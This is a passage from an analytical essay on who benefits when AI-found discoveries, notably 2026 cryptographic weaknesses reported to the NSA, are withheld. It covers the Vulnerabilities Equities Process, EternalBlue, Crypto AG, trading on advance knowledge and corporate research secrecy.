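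Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the faster move that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly but declined to publish the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how promptly the companies reported, or how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

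### Who was told

Britain was among the first to hear of the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) describes a December 3 briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse called it new and valid but would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack required a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

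At least one private company outside the AI laboratories was also told early. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that the government had briefed his company (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). He advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key cipher on the web.

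European officials complained that they knew too little. They were comparing risks and calming the public with little reliable information, much as they had when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, asked whether anyone in Europe would ever see the algorithms and expected the most important information to arrive late.

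NIST, the US agency that sets standards for civilian cryptography, disclosed little more. On December 3 it reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older ones. It named no algorithm, and Soghoian thought its assurance covered only separate research Anthropic had published on November 30, not the secret discoveries. He understood that the experts who knew the details had sworn secrecy and could lose access if they spoke. Under such a rule, the people best able to judge the official account cannot say publicly whether it is right.

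Outsiders tried to infer the withheld details from clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which ciphers the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" for any attack that beats the intended level of security, even an impractical one. The best public attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would be about 270 million times faster and would count as a break, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. The amount of computation the attack needs is therefore the most important withheld fact, because it determines whether the NSA could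 already be using it.

### A regulator that is also a customer

In the same report, on December 6, VandeHei wrote that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He added that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but judged it smart and proactive. He named no models and gave no reasons for individual rejections, so it is hard to tell how often this happens or whether cryptography was the usual concern.

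If NSA staff test a model by asking it questions, as testers normally do, they have some access to the model itself as well as to the companies' reports. There is no public evidence that they have used this access for intelligence purposes.

The NSA may also formalize its position. Reuters' sources said the agency was considering a right to see any significant code-breaking result first, security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptography, and limits on what commercial users can find. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had been right to claim the decision about "who sees what when" for itself.

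Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources noted that the pause had delayed Anthropic by almost two months, while Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that clearance requirements might also cut some non-American cryptographers off from their own work once the government classified it.

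The government argues for tighter control mainly because intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state hackers. Requiring security clearances for the work might reduce that danger, but it would also put more of the work under the control of an agency that breaks codes.

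### Evidence of use, and rules against it

There is no public evidence that the NSA or GCHQ has used the 2026 discoveries to read anyone's messages. That absence is only weak evidence that they have not, because decoding a recorded message leaves no trace and agencies guard their code-breaking successes more closely than almost anything else. Soghoian pointed out that the most recent American successes documented in detail in public records date from the Second World War. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed a lot about how the NSA intercepts data and hacks computers, but very little about how it breaks ciphers.

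Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had found these weaknesses long ago and kept them secret to exploit them, though he offered no evidence that it had. If so, he argued, companies could have begun an orderly replacement years earlier had they been told, and avoided a rushed and expensive one. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" counts against this idea, but he was describing what an American partner had told his agency.

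The December 2 warnings are some evidence of a defensive purpose, because an agency that cared only about spying would not have told the world to change ciphers. But an agency could still have used the attack in the preceding months, or could use it on stored messages. Whitehouse also expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach for criminals. That would make theft from bank accounts less of a worry, but intelligence agencies would gain most from an attack that only states can carry out.

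No known public rule forbids the US government to exploit what the companies told it. A *no-use rule* would stop holders of withheld knowledge from acting on it for their own benefit. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to restrict access to the findings and to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no condition on what the government may do. American surveillance law mostly limits whom the NSA may target and how it handles what it collects, rather than which weaknesses it may use.

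### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. It set up the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* in 2010 and first described it publicly in April 2014, after the Heartbleed flaw was discovered. Bloomberg had reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this. In November 2017 the White House published a full charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*.

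An "equity" here means an agency's stake in the outcome. Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense and also runs the secretariat. A decision goes through these steps:

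1. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it to the secretariat if the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. It describes the flaw, lists the vulnerable products and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, their specialists meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
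4. If they cannot agree, the board, which normally meets once a month, decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote.
5. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the product's maker, within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or stops mattering.

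The charter prioritizes disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. On the defensive side, officials consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. On the other side, they consider the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, whether other means would work, and whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods. They also consider relations with industry and other countries. The charter assigns no numerical weights to these criteria, so two boards could apply them and reach opposite decisions.

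The government also has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can tell people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, inform allies at a classified level, or limit its own use of the flaw. The first two resemble the public guidance of December 2 and the private message to Britain, though the government has not said whether it put the AI discoveries through the process. Limiting its own use is the closest the charter comes to a no-use rule, but it is optional and the public would not normally learn of it.

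The process has several exceptions that matter for AI discoveries. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company can restrict what the United States discloses, so a developer that reports a weakness under a confidentiality agreement could help to keep it secret. The process also excludes flaws that researchers or incident responders intend to disclose quickly, as well as poor configuration and the misuse of intended features. The charter defines "newly discovered" as discovered after February 16, 2010, so it would allow but not require a review of a mathematical weakness that the NSA had found in the 1990s.

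Soghoian thought the process leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter mentions flaws in cryptographic functions that the NSA has certified or approved, but it directs agencies to report them to the NSA, which then submits them for review. This provision could be read as covering a theorem about elliptic curves or only mistakes in particular products, and the NSA would probably be the first to interpret it.

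The government publishes little about this process. The charter requires an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and a 2019 law also requires the government to tell the congressional intelligence committees how many flaws it reviewed and disclosed. The first public count, for the 2023 fiscal year, showed 39 disclosures, including ten flaws that the government had reviewed in an earlier year and kept secret. The government did not reveal how many flaws it was still keeping secret. In 2015 the NSA said that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how long it used them first. The flaws it withheld could also include the most valuable ones.

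In 2018 GCHQ published *The Equities Process*, an outline of how it decides whether to disclose flaws. The process starts from a presumption of disclosure, but it exempts flaws that a partner has already considered in a similar way before sharing them. If the United States reviewed the AI discoveries before telling Britain about them, GCHQ might not have to review them again.

### "Nobody but us"

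American officials have often justified keeping a flaw secret with a test called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", in which an agency considers whether anyone else could exploit the flaw. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, explained the test to The Washington Post in 2013. If using a weakness in encryption took "four acres of Cray computers in the basement", he saw no legal or ethical duty to fix it and thought the agency could exploit it to keep Americans safe.

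*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian and colleagues, 2015) examined a weakness of this kind in Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. Many servers used the same few values of the shared modulus, *q*. An attacker could do one enormous calculation for a given *q* and then break individual connections that used it with little further computation. For a 1,024-bit *q*, Adrian and colleagues estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could finish the calculation in about a year. Breaking the most common 1,024-bit *q* would have let an attacker eavesdrop on connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second would have exposed connections to 66% of the servers that run *virtual private networks*, or encrypted links between offices. Adrian and colleagues thought that leaked NSA documents were consistent with such a break, but they could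 not prove that the agency had achieved it.

An advantage in computing power lasts only while rivals lack the computers. VandeHei reports that the AI companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The need for that much computing power is a barrier much like Hayden's, but several private companies now have computing power on that scale. The barrier may keep out ordinary criminals but not China.

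Exclusivity can also depend on a secret key. Many cryptographers believe the NSA designed Dual EC, a random-number generator it promoted, so that only someone with a certain secret number could predict the output. The network company Juniper used Dual EC in its firewalls, with its own value for one of the generator's constants. In 2012 an intruder replaced that constant, and Juniper did not discover the change until 2015. Whoever chose the new constant could probably decrypt the firewalls' traffic without knowing the original secret number.

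Independent rediscovery undermines the test even when nobody steals or changes anything. Let *v* be the yearly intelligence value of a weakness and *D* the extra damage to the public if a hostile party gets it before a fix. With λ for rediscovery and μ for leaks, as before, keeping the weakness is worthwhile only while

v > (λ + μ)D

Suppose *v* is 100 and there are no leaks. With λ = 0.06, secrecy is worthwhile as long as *D* is below about 1,667. With λ = 0.145 the limit is about 690, and with λ = 1 it is 100, so the damage must be less than the value of one year's intelligence. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure intelligence and closed hospitals on the same scale. But the case for secrecy depends heavily on λ, which officials have to guess.

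The conflict of roles makes a bad guess more likely, because the agency gets *v* while companies, hospitals and foreigners bear most of *D*. If a hostile agency quietly uses the discovery, *v* stays the same, so the first agency may never notice that it has failed its own test.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses separately within the same few months. Unless one learned something from the other, two organizations could do what, under the "nobody but us" assumption, only the government can. They also pointed out in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

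### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It could take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. In *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose. Then it did.* (2017), Nakashima and Timberg reported for The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Former officials told them that it produced an extraordinary amount of foreign intelligence. People at the agency had argued about whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

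A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a stolen tool that exploited the flaw Microsoft had fixed. On May 12 somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and the United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In England it disrupted about a third of the public health service's trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

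In June 2017 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, a destructive program that they aimed at Ukraine but that spread worldwide. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, though EternalBlue does not account for all of it because NotPetya also spread in other ways.

No public evidence shows that anyone else found the EternalBlue flaw during the NSA's five years with it, so the agency may have been right that nobody else had it. It lost that exclusivity through theft, which is covered by μ in the inequality above. Using such tools can also reveal them to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked hacking group had used a related NSA tool since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group had probably copied the tool after seeing it in an attack.

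The timing also gives the NSA a partial defence, because Microsoft had published its fix two months before WannaCry and the victims had not installed it. But if the agency had told Microsoft five years earlier, many more computers would have had the fix by 2017, and the Shadow Brokers would have had much less to publish.

### Crypto AG

The longest-lasting known advantage of this kind came from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Greg Miller, The Washington Post, 2020) draws on internal CIA and West German intelligence histories to show that the two services secretly bought the firm in 1970. The NSA helped design weaknesses into the machines that let the Americans and Germans read customers' messages. The two services also shared the profits from sales.

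In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded had been encrypted on Crypto AG's rigged machines. The United States used these messages to follow Egypt's consultations during the 1978 Camp David peace talks and to monitor Iran during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. It also passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation revealed much less about America's main adversaries than about smaller states, some of them allies.

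Using the intelligence nearly exposed its source. After a bombing at a Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan publicly described evidence of Libya's involvement in enough detail to suggest that the United States was reading Libyan messages. Iran, which also used Crypto AG's machines, became suspicious. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million. The Germans left the partnership soon afterwards, but the CIA kept its share until 2018.

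The Crypto AG case differs from an AI discovery because the agencies created the weakness themselves. The secret was about an organization, not about mathematics, which probably helps explain why it lasted so long. The case is still good evidence of motive, because two democratic states that had a reliable way to read other governments' messages used it for decades, against friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

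### The agencies' defence

Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, made the official case for keeping some software flaws secret in a 2014 blog post, *Heartbleed*. He wrote that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, or that would reveal even more dangerous flaws. He also thought that building up a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws while leaving the public unprotected would not be in the country's interest. EternalBlue and Crypto AG both support his point that secret flaws can yield valuable intelligence, but the evidence comes mainly from former officials and the agencies' own histories, and both officials and agencies have reason to stress their successes. Outsiders can't check how much of the intelligence was available by other means.

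The low rediscovery rates in the RAND study also support the agencies' case for keeping flaws secret. If only about 6% of a stockpile becomes public each year, disclosing a typical flaw deprives an agency of a weapon and probably takes very little from an adversary. The higher estimates and the frequent duplicates in AI bug-hunting weaken this argument, but it may still hold for an obscure flaw.

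The agencies also argue that telling everyone about a flaw means telling attackers. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack whoever has not updated. The problem is worse for a cipher, because replacing one can take years. Whitehouse reported that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, but Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch. Publishing a practical attack on the older encryption in 2026 would leave the remaining traffic exposed in the meantime and let anyone who had stored encrypted traffic start decoding it.

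This is a good reason to keep the method secret while people change ciphers, but not for the agency to use it during those years. A government could withhold the attack, warn the public, and promise not to exploit the weakness itself. It would lose the intelligence but keep the protective benefit of secrecy. Outsiders would find such a promise very hard to verify, since decoding a stored message leaves nothing for them to see.

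## Commercial and financial gain from knowing first

An intelligence agency can read a stored message without leaving a trace, but anyone who wants to make money from withheld knowledge has to trade or sell something. Outsiders therefore have a little more evidence of commercial use, from prices, court filings and product announcements.

### Trading before a warning

Someone who knows that a warning is coming can buy assets that will rise and sell assets that will fall. They can profit from a fall even without owning the asset by *short-selling* it, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back at a lower price. They don't need the withheld text, only the date of the warning and roughly what it will say.

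The encryption warnings of December 2026 moved several markets. Bitcoin was badly exposed because its owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two kinds that Cloudflare's Matthew Prince told people to assume were affected. Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on December 1, the day before the NSA's warning (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, 2026). By the morning of December 3 it had dropped to about $50,900 (Torpey, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, 2026). It recovered to around $54,000 that day (Grigera Naón, *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*, 2026) but was near $43,200 on the afternoon of December 5.

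Shares in cybersecurity companies rose because investors expected more demand for their services. MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns* (2026) gives the price moves before the American stock market opened on December 3. The table shows what a hypothetical $1 million position would have earned, ignoring fees and borrowing costs. The bitcoin positions start at the December 1 close and the share positions at the December 2 close.

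| Position | Price move | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short bitcoin, closed at the December 3 low | −14.6% | $146,000 |
| Short bitcoin, closed at $54,000 | −9.4% | $94,000 |
| Short bitcoin, held until December 5 | −27.5% | $275,000 |
| Short Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | −14% | $140,000 |
| Long Cloudflare | +11% | $110,000 |
| Long Palo Alto Networks | +10% | $100,000 |
| Long CrowdStrike | +8.5% | $85,000 |

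Hardly anyone sells at the exact low, so $94,000 is a more realistic figure for December 3 than $146,000. A trader who borrowed to turn $1 million of their own money into a $5 million position would have gained $470,000 instead of $94,000, but a 20% rise in bitcoin before the warning would have wiped out the whole $1 million.

Timing therefore matters a great deal. Bitcoin had already touched $55,251 in November (Reuters, *Crypto prices sink as US tech companies sound quantum-security alarm*, 2026). Someone who knew about the cryptographic weakness and sold short then would have been down about 8% on December 1. The officials and executives who chose the disclosure date knew when the public would hear of the weakness, but the mathematician who found it might not have.

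Anthropic and OpenAI also chose the date of their joint statement of reassurance, December 5. The Rupture Brief, citing Bitcoin Magazine, reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the statement, then lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon. A buyer who knew the minute of publication in advance could have made up to 3% in those three minutes.

Someone who knows the details keeps an advantage even after a warning that names no cipher, because the public still does not know whether the weaknesses affect the curve that bitcoin uses. If they don't, the fall in bitcoin's price was probably an overreaction, and that person could buy cheaply. If they do, that person could keep betting on a further fall.

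The table probably overstates what the warnings alone were worth, because not all of the fall came from them. Reuters described fears that had been growing in cryptocurrency markets for months, and Torpey noted that coins were moved at about the same time from four bitcoin wallets untouched since around 2010. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed the selling "in significant part" to the NSA's call (quoted in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026)).

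### Did anyone do it?

There is no public evidence that anyone, including Prince and the others who were briefed, traded on advance knowledge of the December warnings. Prince wrote that night that he didn't currently hold any cryptocurrency. The lawyer John Deaton has suggested that traders who lost money might have legal claims, but only if somebody's public warnings were knowingly or recklessly false, which is a different complaint from trading on advance knowledge (EconoTimes, *Deaton Says Bitcoin, Futures and ETF Traders May Have Claims*, 2026).

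It is too early to be very reassured by this. The people who knew in advance worked for several companies and at least two governments, and investigators would need trading records to spot a suspicious pattern. Bitcoin trades can be harder to link to a person than stock trades, because stockbrokers know who their customers are, while bitcoin traders can sometimes use anonymous wallets.

In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), the law professors Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley compared companies that were about to announce a data breach with similar companies that were not. They found unusual options trading in the first group before the announcements, which suggests that some traders had learned of the breaches early. The data could not show who the traders were or how they knew.

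In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 78,496 long-odds bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. It identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets about military action, though a suspicious pattern does not prove that the bettor had inside information. The group also pointed out that if speculators can spot insiders' bets as they happen, foreign militaries can too. In *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, Landymore (2026) described the result as broadcasting military secrets to the world.

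The same could happen with a withheld discovery. A foreign intelligence service that noticed a large, confident bet against bitcoin in November might have inferred that somebody had made progress on elliptic curves. In the model of a fading secret, trading raises μ, the rate of leaks and exposure, so one greedy employee could shorten the exclusivity window for everyone who holds the secret.

### St. Jude Medical

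In 2016 the security company MedSec openly made money from undisclosed security flaws in heart implants. It had spent about 18 months examining implants from several manufacturers and judged St. Jude Medical's security to be the worst. Researchers normally tell the manufacturer first, but MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that sells companies' shares short and then publishes its reasons. MedSec's pay depended partly on how much Muddy Waters made.

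Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016. It claimed that a nearby attacker could make a pacemaker malfunction or drain its battery, partly because of weak security in the bedside transmitter that sends patients' data to their doctors. The report disclosed the flaws to investors but left out the details an attacker would need to exploit them.

St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day, which cut the company's market value by roughly $1.2 billion. A $10 million short position ended at that day's close would have made about $500,000. Abbott Laboratories had already agreed to buy St. Jude for $25 billion, which probably limited the fall. The purchase went through on the agreed terms in January 2017, so a short-seller who waited until then would have gained little.

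St. Jude denied the claims and sued MedSec and Muddy Waters for defamation and market manipulation. Researchers at the University of Michigan also doubted part of the evidence, because they got the same error messages from a pacemaker that was working normally but not connected to a heart. But the security firm Bishop Fox, working for the defendants' lawyers, reported reproducing several of the attacks.

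The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later confirmed the central concern, warning in January 2017 that an attacker could tamper with the transmitter to reach a patient's implant, then drain the battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. It knew of no patients harmed this way. In April it criticized the company for failing to deal properly with risks that an outside assessment had identified in 2014. In August it approved new software, installed during a clinic visit, for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The lawsuit ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the report was accurate or the trade was lawful.

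### Does the profit reward finding flaws?

MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, defended the arrangement by arguing that St. Jude had neglected security for years and might have ignored a private report. The FDA's criticism gives her argument some support. A manufacturer can ignore a researcher's email much more easily than a falling share price. Many manufacturers also pay researchers little or nothing for reporting flaws, whereas a short-seller can pay a lot for a serious one. If more people look for flaws as a result, patients may be safer.

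But the payment depends on how far the shares fall, which is a poor measure of how much danger patients are in. A researcher who profits from the fall gains by exaggerating the danger and by publishing before a fix exists. St. Jude's patients waited a year for the new pacemaker software, and removing an implant is itself risky. The incentive also directs researchers towards large listed companies and away from volunteer projects, which have no shares to short even if thousands of hospitals run their free software.

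The defence is weaker still for the holders of withheld AI discoveries. MedSec made money by telling the public that the flaws existed, whereas a member of a withholding body could build up a position while the public knows nothing, then argue for a warning on a date that suits their trade. The developer has already made and paid for the discovery, so letting a reviewer or an official trade on it does not reward any additional search. As in Hirshleifer's corn example, the reviewer's gain would come mostly at other traders' expense. Insider-trading law forbids some of these trades, though its coverage is uneven.

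### Using the discovery in-house

Using withheld knowledge in production usually pays more slowly than trading on it, but it can go on for years and need not attract attention. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves algorithms, found a better way of assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it revealed that the method had already been in use for more than a year. The method recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, worth about $70 million for every $10 billion of computing.

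Google eventually published this method, which it had not withheld as dangerous, but the case shows how easily a company can profit from an AI-generated discovery before outsiders know it exists. Customers saw no new product, and rivals could not have worked out the method from Google's prices. The cheaper chemical process would be harder to hide because it needs a plant, suppliers and workers.

Knowledge about how to build AI can also improve a company's next model. Buck and Anders mention that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the *Chinchilla scaling laws* before DeepMind published them in 2022. These laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a model larger and training it on more text. DeepMind found that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model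 four times its size that had used about the same amount of computing. A company that knew this early could get a better model for its money, although at least three companies seem to have known it before publication.

Companies can misjudge how exclusive their knowledge is. Buck and Anders heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about training models to reason step by step, wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew the technique. A company that makes this mistake may not realize it has a valuable lead, and may not think to guard the secret or share it.

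Sometimes the holder of a discovery never uses it. Albergotti (2024) recalls in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that IBM developed a simpler kind of computer processor, known as RISC, in 1975 but set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and spent years developing it with government funding. Nearly every smartphone now contains a RISC-based processor. A withheld AI discovery could also go unused, depriving outsiders of its benefits without any gain to the holder.

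Withholding knowledge for safety can also protect a production advantage in a way that ordinary secrecy would not. Suppose a developer keeps the chemical process to itself and trains its public model to refuse questions about that kind of chemistry. The refusals make an accident or attack less likely, but they also make it harder for a rival manufacturer to rediscover the process. If the developer's own staff can still use an unrestricted model, λ falls for outsiders while the developer's research continues as before. A patent would give the developer a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the method, but these restrictions could give it a similar advantage without publication.

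Early knowledge also helps a company have a product ready when demand arrives. The morning after the December warnings, Cloudflare moved its target for fully adopting post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027, according to Torpey. The government had briefed it beforehand. Preparing to protect customers is not improper, but a competitor that learned of the problem from the news started later. The same question of who gets a head start arises whenever a developer chooses which organizations may repair their systems first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

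### Secrecy that suits both safety and competition

AI companies began publishing less long before anyone worried about broken ciphers. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper on the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models.

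Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. The Financial Times also reported that the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind replied that it routinely published work on security flaws after giving the affected companies time to fix them.

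No later public account shows that DeepMind has dropped the embargo, though it has continued to publish some major work. In June 2025 it released a paper on AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. It also described AlphaEvolve in a long technical paper, but did not release the system's code. This looks more like selective publication than a general move to secrecy. Accounts of the 2025 rules describe mainly commercial motives, so the DeepMind case is evidence that companies withhold research to compete, but not that they cite safety as a pretext for doing so.

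In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not revealing the model's size, training data or methods. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

Outsiders can have trouble telling whether a company is withholding results for safety or for competitive advantage, because the same discovery is often both dangerous and profitable. Suppose a company has 100 unpublished results. Twenty are dangerous and useful to rivals, 20 are dangerous but commercially worthless, 20 are harmless but useful to rivals, and 40 are neither dangerous nor useful to rivals. If the company cares only about safety, it withholds the 40 dangerous results. If it cares only about competition, it withholds the 40 that would help rivals. In either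 case, it can truthfully announce that it has withheld 40 results, 20 of which are both dangerous and useful to rivals.

An outside reviewer could learn much more from the results on which the two companies differ. If a company freely publishes dangerous work that has no commercial value but hides harmless work that would help a rival, safety is probably not its main concern. Papers that merely embarrass Gemini count as harmless work. The reviewer would need to see both what the company published and what it withheld, and be independent enough to report an awkward pattern.

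Torpey reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. This limited OpenAI's own work, which a purely commercial restriction would not normally do. But the government had asked the companies to pause, so the instruction may reflect official pressure more than OpenAI's priorities.

The length of a delay can also suggest whether its purpose is safety or commercial advantage. Security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. A six-month embargo on a new training method gives the company time to use the method before its rivals can, even though there is no flaw to repair. A delay for safety should end when the danger has passed, which may be much sooner or much later than six months.

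A company that profits from keeping a discovery secret may still be right that the discovery is dangerous. Evidence of the profit is a good reason for outsiders to ask for independent review, but it doesn't show that publication would be safe. Rivals who call the safety argument a pretext also stand to gain from seeing the research.

### What an employee's knowledge is worth

Most AI company employees never see a withheld discovery. Buck and Anders estimated that inside access was worth about two and a half months of foresight. They thought the most useful private knowledge concerned safety work: how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong and how they prevent misuse. They ranked early knowledge of new models' capabilities second and technical advances in building them last. They argued that companies have few important technical secrets, since open models, whose weights anyone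 can download, are not far behind private ones despite using less computing power. But they added that their developers had probably trained open models partly on private models' outputs, which makes the gap in technique look smaller than it is.

Employees also know mainly about their own company. Buck and Anders often hear good gossip about one laboratory from friends at another. The success of ChatGPT and the quality of a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised even staff at the leading companies. Inside information had moderately changed some employees' views about the dangers of AI, while others said it had made little difference.

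Two and a half months can be a long time in finance. A secret that earns 100 a year would earn about 21 in that period, and a trader needs only a few days to profit from one. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's cryptography work had been on hold since October, so an employee who knew why would have had at least a month's notice of the December 2 warning. The reason for the hold could have been worth more to a trader than everything else the employee knew about AI.

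We can therefore learn little from the average about the few people who know the most valuable secrets. Buck and Anders also warn that if AI speeds up AI research, much more will happen in two months, and the leading company may share less of it. California already requires large developers to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. But a report could arrive after an employee had used the information, and the law does not require the company to reveal its discoveries.

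## Giving defenders the knowledge first

A person who learns of a flaw early may be able to profit from it, but repairing the flaw usually requires telling someone early. If the finder publishes it without warning defenders first, attackers and defenders learn of it at the same moment, and the attackers usually need less time to act. They only have to write working attack code, while the defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on perhaps millions of machines. A *head start*, meaning the chance to prepare or repair before outsiders know of the problem, makes up some of the difference.

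Some flaws can hardly be fixed safely unless defenders learn of them first. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fault in the domain name system, which turns a web address into the number that computers use to reach the site. An attacker could plant a false number and send customers who typed their bank's correct address to a forged site. The fault lay in the system's design, so nearly every maker's software had it, and the first maker to publish a fix would have shown attackers how to exploit the fault in all the others' software. Kaminsky told a small group of engineers, who met at Microsoft's headquarters in March and agreed to release their fixes together, which they did on July 8. He asked everyone to avoid public speculation for another month, but the details came out after 13 days. If he had published in March, attackers could have started using the fault months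 before most people had a fix.

### From private report to publication

Kaminsky's plan was an unusually large example of *coordinated disclosure*. Ordinarily, the finder first reports the flaw privately to whoever can repair it. For the faulty brakes, that is the car manufacturer. For software, it is the company that sells the program or, if the program is open-source, the *maintainers* who look after its code, often as volunteers.

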